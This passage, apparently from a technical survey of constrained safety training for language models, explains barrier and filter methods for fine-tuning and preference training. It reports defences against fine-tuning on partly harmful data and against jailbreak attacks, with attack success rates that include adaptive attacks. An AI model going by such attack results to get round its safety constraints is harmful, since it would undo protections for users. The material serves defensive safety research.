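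Resetting the reference to the latest policy also moves the anchor, and it weakens a Bregman barrier because the barrier's penalty returns to zero at each reset. In the running example, resetting once after training and then training again raises the unsafe probability from 0.075 to 0.083 and lowers refusals from 7% to 1%. The limit still holds, but with further resets the policy approaches it, and KL stops tying the policy to the original model. A developer who wants both resets for stable training and a lasting anchor would need two references, one that is reset and one that stays fixed.

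## Filters that correct each update or each output

A filter changes an ordinary training update only if the update would use up the margin too quickly, whereas a barrier in the objective or in the distance affects every update, including those that carry no risk. The idea comes from control engineering, where such filters keep robots and vehicles out of dangerous states.

### A condition on the rate of change

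Take any system whose state changes over time, and a margin h that is zero or positive when the state is safe. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system starting in the safe set stays there exactly when h is not falling at any point where h = 0. His condition applies only at the edge, so a controller could head for the edge at full speed and then have to stop at once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which applies everywhere. In its simplest form it is

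dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ > 0 is the barrier gain. A margin h is a control barrier function if some available control always satisfies this condition. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may fall. Multiplying through by e^(κt) shows that h e^(κt) never decreases, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−κt) and never reaches zero. If noise pushes the system out of the safe set, h is negative and the condition forces it to rise again.

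Many controls may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the original controller proposed. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022) carried this over to optimisation in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*. The state is now the set of weights, and the proposal is the direction v that ordinary training would take. The filtered direction is

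d = v + λ∇h, with λ = max(0, −(∇h·v + κh)/‖∇h‖²).

Suppose h = 0.05 and κ = 2, so the margin may fall at a rate of 0.1. If v would lower it at a rate of 0.08, λ is zero and the update goes through unchanged. If the rate would be 0.3 and ‖∇h‖² = 4, then λ = (0.3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.05. At the limit, where h = 0, λ would be 0.3/4 = 0.075. A log barrier's multiplier, η/h, is positive everywhere and infinite at the limit. Early control barrier functions also went to infinity there, but Ames and colleagues note that engineers now usually prefer the finite version because it still works outside the safe set.

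The filter doesn't bias the result. If training stops with λ above zero, the condition holds with equality and h is no longer changing, so h must be zero. The policy is then at the limit, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that, under a regularity condition on the constraints, the stopping points are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

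Training happens in discrete steps. A step with learning rate α changes the margin by about α∇h·d, so the condition keeps the new margin at or above (1 − ακ)h to first order. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this discrete-time form. The product ακ is the share of the remaining margin that one update may use. C3PO also limits this share, but with a penalty. The next table applies the rule to the running example with a step limit and no anchor. Each update lowers the unsafe response's reward just enough to satisfy the rule.

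| Updates | Unsafe probability, share 10% | Share 50% | Share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

### Limiting how many safe answers get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply the filter to the weights of language models during supervised fine-tuning. They start from a set of prompts with safe answers. For each one, the degradation is the drop in the answer's log-probability since the start of fine-tuning:

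Δ = log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x).

The developer chooses an allowance τ and a threshold b and requires that at most a fraction b of the examples have Δ above τ. Entesari and Fazlyab call this a chance constraint. They prefer it to a limit on average degradation because the average can stay low despite a few severe failures.

A count of bad examples jumps from one value to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with an upper bound, giving each example the cost

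max(0, 1 + s(Δ − τ)),

where s is a slope. This cost is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so keeping its average below b also keeps the fraction of bad examples below b. The margin is h = b − average cost, and the filter uses the formula above with v as the negative gradient of the fine-tuning loss. They also describe an exponential bound, which is smooth everywhere, but use the straight-line version in their experiments.

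The main settings are τ = 0.1, s = 10 and b = 0.05, which simplify the cost to max(0, 10Δ) and limit the average of the positive degradations to 0.005 nats. This still guarantees that at most 5% of the examples lose more than 0.1 nats, but it is much stricter than the original requirement. A model that lost 0.006 nats on every example would fail, although no answer had become even 1% less likely. The settings also remove most of the intended focus on the worst cases, since the cost gives the same weight per nat to an answer that has lost 0.001 nats as to one that has lost 5.

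### Results on poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset and used the result as the reference. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). A classifier judged the final models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers, then accuracy on the task. AsFT, an earlier defence, penalises weight changes that point away from the direction of safety training.

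| Model and task | Reference | No defence | AsFT | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 37.1 / 95.2 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 37.4 / 90.7 | 34.0 / 92.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 34.8 / 13.8 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 52.9 / 97.2 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
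| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 54.7 / 89.2 | 53.6 / 90.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 80.0 / 98.2 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 80.1 / 89.2 | 78.5 / 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

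The filter kept the harm rate within about one percentage point of the reference's in every row. AsFT came close to the same harm rates, so the filter's clearest advantage is its accuracy on GSM8K. But the references were often harmful themselves. The first stage raised Llama's harm rate from 55.3% to 78.6% and the larger Qwen model's from 43.4% to 54.6%. The filter preserved those rates because it only limits degradation relative to the reference.

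The filter also blocked harmless learning. When only 5% of the GSM8K training examples were harmful, the smaller Qwen model reached 39.5% accuracy with the filter and 66.5% without it. SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task gradient and the gradient of a KL term on safety data, reached 62.3% accuracy with a harm rate of 41.5%, only slightly higher than the filter's 38.6%.

Entesari and Fazlyab also tested the filter starting from safer reference models, which they made with a defence called Antibody. Fine-tuning with the filter raised the smaller Qwen model's harm rate from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task, and Llama's from 42.6% to between 54.3% and 64.1%. The researchers suggest that the probabilities of the safe answers don't capture all of the added safety, and that a safer reference may need a smaller τ. The filter still gave the lowest harm rates of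 any method on GSM8K from these starting points.

### Whether the weights stay inside the limit

In theory, weights that start inside the feasible set never leave it. The proof assumes that h and its gradient are known exactly and that the weights move continuously in the filtered direction. The experiments depart from these assumptions in several ways.

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so ακ = 1. To first order, this only requires the next step to be feasible, as in the last column of the running example. At their learning rate of 0.00001, κ is 100,000. Allibhoy and Cortés show that as κ grows, the method turns into projected gradient flow, which ignores a limit until it reaches it. If S bounds the curvature of h, the margin after a step is at least

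(1 − ακ)h − Sα²‖d‖²/2.

The first term is zero when ακ = 1, so no margin is left to offset the error from curvature. A gain ten times smaller would keep 90% of the margin.

The weights don't move in the filtered direction either, because the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient and adds momentum. Suppose ∇h = (1, 2) and the filter returns d = (2, −1). Moving along d would keep the margin constant to first order. But AdamW's first step uses roughly only the sign of each component, so the weights move along (1, −1), which lowers the margin.

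An optimizer with momentum needs a different filter, because weights that are still inside the limit may be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (Gao and Martínez, 2026) filters the acceleration instead, using a condition that depends on the current velocity, the margin and the curvature of h. Gao and Martínez prove that the weights stay feasible, but their proof assumes continuous time, a strongly convex loss and concave margins. Fine-tuning a language model meets none of these assumptions.

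The estimates are also noisy, because each update uses only ten safety examples. Suppose 5% of all the examples have a cost of 1 and the rest have 0, so the true margin is zero. About 60% of batches will contain no bad examples, and for those the program will estimate the margin at its maximum of 0.05. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest subtracting a buffer ρ from the estimated margin, much as ZO-LBPG subtracts an allowance for error. But the standard error in this case is 0.069, and any buffer above 0.05 would make the reference itself count as unsafe, because its own margin is only 0.05. With 1,000 examples the standard error would be 0.007. They report no value for ρ, and a buffer doesn't correct errors in the gradient.

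Some settings start outside the feasible set. With s = 1, the reference has an average cost of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.05, so the filter has to make the safe answers more likely than they were at the start. That run ended with a harm rate of 30.3%, slightly below the 32.0% at the main setting, so the low harm rates don't depend on the guarantee.

They also solved the same constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Harm was lower with the filter than with the multiplier on GSM8K (30.3% against 38.0%) and AG News (32.4% against 34.6%), and about equal on SST-2. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. They consider these results consistent with the filter satisfying the constraint throughout training, but the scores come from finished models, and they don't report the constraint's value during training. The filter requires a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubled the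 time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds.

### Filtering updates in preference training

The correction works with any proposed update direction, so a developer could replace the fine-tuning gradient with the DPO or RLHF gradient. The simplest version would keep the constraint on safe answers. It needs only log-probabilities, which DPO already computes, and no new responses.

If the safe answers are sampled from the reference, the filter acts much like the KL term on safety prompts described earlier, except that it limits only the positive part of each example's degradation. The objective would still need the ordinary KL penalty to prevent harmless nonsense on other prompts, and that penalty would form part of the proposed direction.

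Limiting the rate of harmful answers would require sampling new responses at each step and scoring them with a cost model. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, and the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, about 60% of batches of 512 responses contain no harmful answer. For those batches, the estimated cost gradient is zero, so the filter has no direction in which to correct the update. Entesari and Fazlyab leave constraints on the model's own responses to future work.

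When there are several limits, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at each step, and there may be no direction that satisfies them all. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such conflicts between limits as an open problem for strict filters, along with deadlock, where a filter prevents any useful movement.

### Filters on the model's output

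Filters can also act while a trained model writes its answer. These filters don't change the weights, the training objective or the KL anchor, so a developer could add one after any kind of preference training. The methods below work on the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn a safety polytope (SaP), a region of hidden states bounded by flat faces. If a hidden state falls outside the region, the method searches for a nearby one inside with a few steps of gradient descent. This reduced the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B and from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B. They acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory and that Ministral often gave incoherent answers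 under attack.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat faces with small neural networks and uses them as control barrier functions. It treats the change in hidden state from one token to the next as the system's velocity, and corrects that change with a closed-form filter like the one above. It combines several barriers into one using a smooth version of the minimum. The figures are attack success rates. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack against the defended model.

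| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

In Tran and colleagues' tests, SaP did much worse on Llama and Ministral than in its original tests, perhaps because they used harmful requests that were absent from its training data. BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP. BarrierSteer mostly had little effect on ordinary tasks, but it reduced Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.9% to 13.0%.

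Their theorem guarantees that each correction satisfies the barrier condition if the hidden state moves as their one-step approximation assumes. The table uses a gain of 0.01, which requires a hidden state outside the safe region to reduce its remaining violation by only 1% per token, so half the violation could remain after 69 tokens. Qwen2-1.5B refused more harmless requests at higher gains, from 29% at 0.01 to 77% at 1. The theorem also covers only the learned barriers, which may not accurately capture what makes an answer harmful.

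Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove more about a simpler model. An ordinary control barrier function lets the margin h shrink towards zero, so they set a minimum clearance ε and use a function that goes to infinity as h approaches ε, such as log(h/(h − ε)). Their filter adjusts the first token's representation to keep the last token's toxicity score below a threshold. If the starting state is not approaching the limit too fast, the margin never falls below the smaller of its starting value and a chosen target above ε.

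The proof treats the network's layers as continuous time and requires a smooth toxicity score and no limit on the size of corrections. It also holds only while the first token still influences the score. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens and one attention head. In the median trial, the smallest margin from the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the corrections were about 56 times as large. The margin still fell below ε in 1.3% of trials. They think this may be because the program updates the correction at intervals instead of continuously.

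## How updates behave near the limit

Every method in the earlier sections changes the policy's updates as its expected cost nears the threshold. How abruptly the updates change determines how large a step training can take there and how much noise it can tolerate.

### Curvature and the remaining gap

Curvature measures how fast the slope of an objective changes. In a direction with curvature k, gradient ascent with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αk at each step, so it diverges if α exceeds 2/k. The same learning rate applies in every direction, so the direction with the most curvature limits progress in all the others. Conditioning refers to how unequal these curvatures are.

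A log barrier's slope is η/h, and its curvature in the cost direction is η/h². With η = 0.1, cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the curvature from 0.4 to 40. The learning rate then has to stay below 0.05. If the curvature along the limit is 1, each step closes less than 5% of the remaining distance in that direction.

At the barrier's optimum the margin is η/λ, so the curvature there is λ²/η. Reducing η brings the policy closer to the constrained optimum but worsens the conditioning.

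A quadratic penalty has the same tradeoff between gap and curvature, but the policy settles beyond the limit. The penalty subtracts ρ/2 times the squared violation, so its slope is ρ times the violation and its curvature is ρ. The policy settles where the slope equals the multiplier λ, which leaves a violation of λ/ρ. For both methods, the curvature times the remaining gap equals λ. The table compares them in the running example with equal curvature.

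| Curvature in the cost direction | Barrier weight η | Margin left by the barrier | Violation left by the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| 78 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 680 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

In the last row, the learning rate has to stay below 0.003, so the error along a direction with curvature 1 takes about 235 steps to halve.

### Kinks and oscillations

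An exact penalty leaves no gap and adds no curvature, but its slope jumps at the limit. Near the constrained optimum of the running example, each extra unit of expected cost raises the KL-penalised objective by 0.82. With a penalty weight of 2, the slope is 0.82 just inside the limit and −1.18 just outside, so the steps never shrink. At a learning rate of 0.01, the expected cost rises by 0.008 per step until it crosses the limit, then falls by 0.012. With a weight of 10, it falls by 0.092 and needs about eleven steps to climb back. This may partly explain why Pandit and colleagues' policies became too cautious at a weight of 30. A shrinking learning rate stops the oscillation but slows progress in every direction.

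An adaptive multiplier adds neither curvature nor a kink. Let x be the expected cost minus the threshold, k the curvature of the KL-penalised objective in the cost direction, and a the rate at which the multiplier responds to x. Close to the solution, and for small steps,

x′ = −kx − (λ − λ*) and λ′ = ax, so x″ + kx′ + ax = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring, which oscillates when k² < 4a. With a = 1 and k = 0.2, each swing is about 53% as large as the one before. With k = 0, the swings never shrink, as in the earlier case without a KL anchor.

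*CSPO* supplies some damping of its own. Its method keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty on violations, which raises the effective multiplier to

λ + f w max(0, x), with w = 1/(‖∇E[c]‖² + ε),

where f is the share of the violation that a step aims to remove and ε is a small constant. The added curvature is f w‖∇E[c]‖², which is always below 1, so a steep constraint doesn't require a smaller learning rate. The extra term vanishes at the limit, so the solutions stay the same. In tests on simulated robots, the method returned to safety faster than other multiplier and penalty methods. It does nothing until the policy has broken the limit, however. Where the cost gradient is nearly zero, w becomes very large, so the program clips it and averages it over time.

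### How the barrier metric changes a step

C-TRPO puts its barrier in the distance between policies, so the curvature affects the length of a step in each direction and not the objective. For a small change d in the policy's parameters, the distance is approximately ½ dᵀMd, where

M = G + κ g gᵀ and κ = η/h².

G is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the KL divergence for small steps, and g is the gradient of the expected cost. Milosevic and colleagues derive this matrix for a general barrier function. For the barrier −log h, κ = η/h².

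If v is the reward gradient, a KL trust region moves the policy along u = G⁻¹v, and C-TRPO moves it along M⁻¹v. M differs from G only by the product of one vector with itself, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse:

M⁻¹ = G⁻¹ − κ G⁻¹g gᵀG⁻¹ / (1 + κs), where s = gᵀG⁻¹g.

Here s is the squared length of the cost gradient in the KL metric. Applying the formula to v gives the new direction,

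d = u − [κ(g·u)/(1 + κs)] G⁻¹g.

Taking the product with g shows how fast the expected cost now changes:

g·d = (g·u)/(1 + κs) = (g·u) × h²/(h² + ηs).

With η = 0.1 and s = 1, motion towards the limit is multiplied by 0.71 at a margin of 0.5 and by 0.024 at a margin of 0.05. If u runs along the limit, g·u is zero and d equals u, so the motion is unaffected. In general, u has a part that leaves the cost unchanged and a part along G⁻¹g, and only the second shrinks. By contrast, when a barrier objective is trained by gradient ascent, the small learning rate slows both parts.

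The barrier x log x, which Milosevic and colleagues used in their C-TRPO experiments, has κ = η/h, so the factor is h/(h + ηs). At a margin of 0.05, this factor is 0.33, which restrains the update much less than a factor of 0.024 would.

The right η depends on how rare harm is. If the policy can represent any distribution and the cost is 0 or 1, s is the variance of the cost, p(1 − p), where p is the rate of harmful answers. The factor for −log h reaches one half when h² = ηs. For this to happen when p is halfway to a small threshold b, η has to be about b/2. If the threshold is one harmful answer in a thousand, η should be about 0.0005. With η = 0.1, the factor at the same point would be only 0.005, and the policy would hardly approach the threshold.

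These factors assume a fixed learning rate. C-TRPO instead lengthens each step until it reaches the edge of a trust region of size δ, which undoes part of the shrinkage. If the reward gradient points straight at the limit, the cost changes by √(2δs/(1 + κs)), which approaches h√(2δ/η) as the margin shrinks. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, one step uses about 45% of the margin. If η is below 2δ, a step taken close to the limit crosses it, because the quadratic approximation of the distance stays finite at the limit. The program therefore checks the full surrogate divergence after each proposed step and shortens the step if the divergence exceeds δ.

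### Why Newton's method tolerates poor conditioning

*Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) recounts how concern about conditioning drove most researchers away from barrier methods. Lootsma and Murray showed in the late 1960s that the barrier's matrix of second derivatives becomes increasingly ill-conditioned near the solution, and other methods without this problem were appearing. After barrier methods were revived in the 1980s, researchers noticed that computed solutions were far more accurate than the conditioning suggested.

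Newton's method finds its step by solving a system of equations:

(matrix of curvatures) × step = gradient.

This divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so directions with high curvature no longer limit the step size in the others. Near a typical solution, the barrier's matrix has one curvature of order 1/η for each constraint at its limit, and the rest are of order 1, so its condition number is of order 1/η.

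Rounding errors should have little effect on the Newton step. The worst ones come from computing a tiny margin as the difference between two nearly equal numbers, but Forsgren and colleagues explain that these errors lie almost entirely in the steep directions, where Newton's method divides them by the large curvature. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ in a direction with curvature 10⁶ changes the step by only 10⁻¹⁶. Rewriting the equations in a well-conditioned form is therefore unlikely to give a more accurate step.

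This result requires a point near the central path, margins not much smaller than η, and a numerically stable direct solver, which factorises the whole matrix. Stephen Wright (2001), in *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, reaches a similar conclusion for methods that solve for the variables and their multipliers together.

The classical method does have a serious flaw, but it lies in the exact Newton step. Suppose training has reached the optimum for η and then lowers the weight to η′. The next Newton step changes the margin by approximately

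−h(η/η′ − 1).

If η′ is a tenth of η, the Newton step would reduce the margin by nine times its current size. In the running example, lowering η from 0.01 to 0.001 should reduce the margin from 0.011 to 0.0012, but the Newton step would reduce it by about 0.10 and leave the policy far outside the limit. This happens because the change in η makes the multiplier estimate η′/h ten times too small. Forsgren and colleagues favour methods that treat the multiplier as a separate unknown, so that changing η doesn't spoil the estimate.

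Very large problems need iterative solvers, which approximate the Newton step without factorising the matrix. In *Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization*, Gould (1999) proposes transforming the system to isolate the main cause of ill-conditioning. The Sherman–Morrison formula can do something similar for C-TRPO by letting the program solve two systems with G alone, one for the reward gradient and one for the cost gradient, and then combine the results.

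*The Iterative Solution of Linear Systems Arising in the Primal-Dual Interior Point* (Rees, 2016) examines how accurate such a solver must be in linear programming. With a suitable measure of error, the error must shrink in proportion to the square root of the duality measure, where the duality measure equals η on the central path. Earlier analyses had suggested proportionality to the duality measure itself. Reducing η a hundredfold therefore requires only a tenfold reduction in error.

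### Why Adam and minibatches do not

Language-model training can't factorise a matrix with billions of rows. It usually uses Adam, which, like its variant AdamW, rescales each weight's gradient separately. This helps when the steep direction lines up with individual weights, but a cost gradient usually involves many weights at once.

With two weights, suppose the barrier has curvature 40 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and the rest of the objective adds curvature 1 in every direction. The matrix is then

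[21 20; 20 21],

with curvatures of 41 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The two weights have the same curvature of 21, so rescaling them separately can't reduce the ratio of 41 to 1. Newton's method would remove the imbalance completely.

A brief encounter with the limit can also shrink Adam's updates long afterwards. Adam rescales each update using a running average of squared gradients, often with a decay rate of 0.999. One gradient a hundred times the usual size makes that average about eleven times larger, which cuts later updates to the affected weights by a factor of about 3.3. The excess in the average takes about 700 steps to halve.

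Unlike rounding error, minibatch noise affects flat directions as well as steep ones, because it comes from sampling different prompts and responses. It is also many orders of magnitude larger, and a gradient step doesn't divide it by the curvature.

### Errors in the margin

The barrier's multiplier, η/h, has to be computed from an estimate of the margin h. A small error in that estimate changes the multiplier by about η/h² times the error, the same factor as in the curvature. With η = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.2, and an error of 0.01 changes it by only about 0.004. At a margin of 0.05, the correct multiplier is 2, but the same error gives 1.67 or 2.5, depending on its sign. An error in the cost gradient is multiplied only by η/h, which is 2 at that margin.

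*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) analyses how noisy estimates affect LB-SGD, the algorithm that Ni and Kamgarpour later adapted to reinforcement learning. The barrier gradient contains a ratio of two noisy estimates, so it is biased even if both estimates are right on average. It can also have heavy tails, because dividing by a margin estimate near zero produces a very large ratio.

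Suppose a policy in the running example gives the unsafe response 9% of the time, so its margin is 0.01. An estimate from 1,024 responses has a standard error of about 0.009, so about 13% of estimates put the margin at zero or below. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the margin would take about 82,000 responses per update. The reference has a margin of 0.05, so it would need about 1,900.

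ZO-LBPG's allowance for error makes the multiplier too large, but Chen and colleagues show that the excess is at most a third if the allowance is at most an eighth of the margin. The amplification also explains why their safety theorem permits errors of order η in the gradients but only η² in the margins. At the smallest margin the theorem allows, which is proportional to η, gradient errors are multiplied by a constant (η/h), but margin errors are multiplied by a factor of order 1/η (η/h²). Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires 100 times as many samples for the gradients and 10,000 times as many for the margins.

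For general non-convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues' method takes about ε⁻³ updates with ε⁻⁴ measurements each, or ε⁻⁷ measurements in total. ε measures how nearly the result satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, and halving it takes 128 times as many measurements. Even when ε is small, the result may be far from the best policy.

### Approaching the limit with a multiplier

*Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) avoids the ratio by returning to a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The program stores λ as a separate number, so the gradient of reward minus λ times cost doesn't grow without bound near the limit. The method starts with a large λ and lowers it, rather than raising λ after violations.

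This works because, with one constraint and a concave objective, the best policy for any λ at or above λ* satisfies the constraint. The method repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the margin h from a batch of measurements.
2. Lower λ by an amount proportional to h.
3. Find the best policy for the new λ, searching only within a distance h/L of the current policy, where L bounds how fast the cost can change.

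Limiting how much λ is reduced ensures that the new best policy lies within the search region, where no policy can break the constraint. Training stops when λh is small enough.

The starting multiplier must also be large enough to keep the first search safe. Dividing the largest possible improvement in the objective by the starting margin gives a large enough value. In the running example, the KL-penalised objective is 0.70 at the reference and 1.008 at its unconstrained maximum, so the starting multiplier is 0.308/0.05 ≈ 6.2. The table is calculated by lowering λ by 5h each time and assuming that the program finds each best policy exactly.

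| Reductions | Multiplier λ | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 0.000002 |
| 8 | 2.22 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.038 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.091 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.0999 |

The ordinary adaptive multiplier broke the limit for ten consecutive steps in the same example, while this method never does. It first makes the policy almost perfectly safe and then gradually allows more unsafe responses until their probability reaches the threshold.

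The margin now affects only the size of the search region and how far λ falls, so an error of up to about an eighth of the margin is acceptable. The next table compares the number of measurements the theory requires to reach accuracy ε, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Type of problem | LB-SGD | Safe primal-dual, one constraint | Safe primal-dual, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ |
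| Convex | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Non-convex | ε⁻⁷ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁷ |

When there are several constraints, Usmanova and Levy replace them with a smoothed version of their maximum, whose higher curvature slows convergence. Their method then loses its advantage over LB-SGD on non-convex problems, which include training a network's weights.

The best rates depend on strong convexity, which for a maximisation problem means that the objective curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. When the objective lacks this property, Usmanova and Levy add a penalty on squared distance from the starting point, which also acts as an anchor. In the non-convex case, they repeatedly move the penalty's centre to the latest solution, much like a reference reset. The KL penalty already supplies strong convexity over response probabilities, so removing it would also remove the strong convexity this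 method relies on.

The algorithm has to solve a training problem for every value of λ, and the non-convex version adds another loop around that. It also needs bounds on the curvature and on how fast the cost can change, which nobody knows for a language model. Usmanova and Levy compared it with LB-SGD on a synthetic problem with two variables, which is very different from preference training.

### Step caps, clipping and relaxed barriers

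LB-SGD handles the barrier's curvature by capping the learning rate. With one constraint, the cap is the inverse of

S + 10ηS/h + 8ηθ²/h²,

where S bounds the curvature of the reward and the cost, and θ is the rate at which the cost changes in the direction of the step. With η = 0.1 and S = θ = 1, the largest learning rate is 0.16 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.003 at a margin of 0.05. If the step runs along the limit, θ is zero and the cap at the smaller margin rises to 0.048. This makes it less restrictive than older caps, which assumed that every step could raise the cost at the maximum rate. But near the limit the barrier gradient points mostly away from it, so θ is rarely close to zero, and the small learning rate slows useful motion along the limit too. The cap also requires a known S. Too high a value wastes time, while too low a value invalidates the safety proof.

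Gradient clipping is easier to add, because it shortens any gradient above a chosen length and needs no such constants. BSO relies on it to control the extreme gradients that large safety constants produce. Clipping keeps the direction of each batch's gradient but distorts the average over batches, especially when harm is rare. Suppose one batch in 20 contains harmful answers and gives a cost gradient of length 20, while the others give zero, so the average length is 1. Clipping each gradient to length 1 reduces that average to 0.05 but leaves reward gradients shorter than 1 unchanged. On average, the clipped updates push towards safety only a twentieth as strongly as intended.

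A relaxed barrier instead stops the multiplier from rising once the margin falls below a chosen value s₀. The common choice s₀ = η² does little to improve conditioning, because the curvature can still reach 1/η³ just above s₀, which is 1,000 at η = 0.1. If the developer knows an upper bound Λ on the correct multiplier, setting s₀ = η/Λ keeps the curvature at or below Λ²/η. In the running example, with the earlier bound Λ = 1.35 and η = 0.01, the maximum curvature is 182 and the optimum does not change.

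In exchange, the developer gives up the infinite penalty at the limit and has to rely on the bound. If the reward for the unsafe response rises from 2 to 3, the correct multiplier becomes 1.82, which is above the cap. The policy then gives the unsafe response 22% of the time, more than twice the threshold.

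## What the guarantees cover

A safety guarantee holds for a specific quantity, at a specific time and under specific assumptions. For nearly all the methods above, the quantity is the expected score from a cost model. For comparison, HC-RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tests the finished policy on held-out prompts before releasing it. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a separate limit for each training example.

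The table lists what each method achieves in theory, under its own assumptions. "Exact" entries assume exact values for every cost and gradient, and the ones for safety at the end also assume that training finds the global optimum.

| Method | When the limit holds | Certainty | Bias in the optimum | Safe start needed | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multiplier (Safe RLHF) | Only averaged over all updates | Exact | None | No | 7B |
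| Fixed price on violations (Pandit and colleagues) | At the end | Exact, to within ε | None if the price is high enough | No | 7B (cost model) |
| Relaxed log barrier (L3Ms, MOPO) | At the end | Exact | Up to mη | No | 8B |
| Strict log barrier (ZO-LBPG) | During training | High probability | About mη | Yes | 3B, with 8 trainable parameters |
| Barrier in the distance (C-TRPO) | During training, for infinitely small updates | Exact | None | Yes | None |
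| Receding penalty (C3PO) | Intended for the end | No proof for the whole run | None | No | None |
| Gradient filter (Entesari and Fazlyab) | During training, for infinitely small updates | Exact | None | Yes | 9B |
| Held-out test (HC-RLHF) | At the end | High probability | Some, from a pessimistic limit | No | 3B |
| Limit on each example (Hounie and colleagues) | At the end, on training examples | Exact | None unless relaxed | No | 7B |

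None of the proofs of safety during training covers the language-model experiment listed in the same row. ZO-LBPG's run used far fewer responses than its theorem requires. The filter's run used small batches and an optimiser that changes the filtered direction. High-probability guarantees also weaken as training gets longer. ZO-LBPG's guarantee can fail with probability δ at each update, so keeping the total risk below 5% over 300 updates requires δ to be about 0.00017.

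### Low averages and severe failures

Most of these methods limit an average, which does little to constrain the worst answers. Suppose costs are never negative, the limit on the average is b, and a cost above s counts as severe. Let q be any share of prompts small enough that qs < b. A policy whose answers have a cost of b/q on those prompts and zero on the rest meets the limit, because its average cost is q × b/q = b. Since b/q is greater than s, every answer on those prompts is severe. Entesari and Fazlyab use this argument to justify limiting the share of safe answers that get worse.

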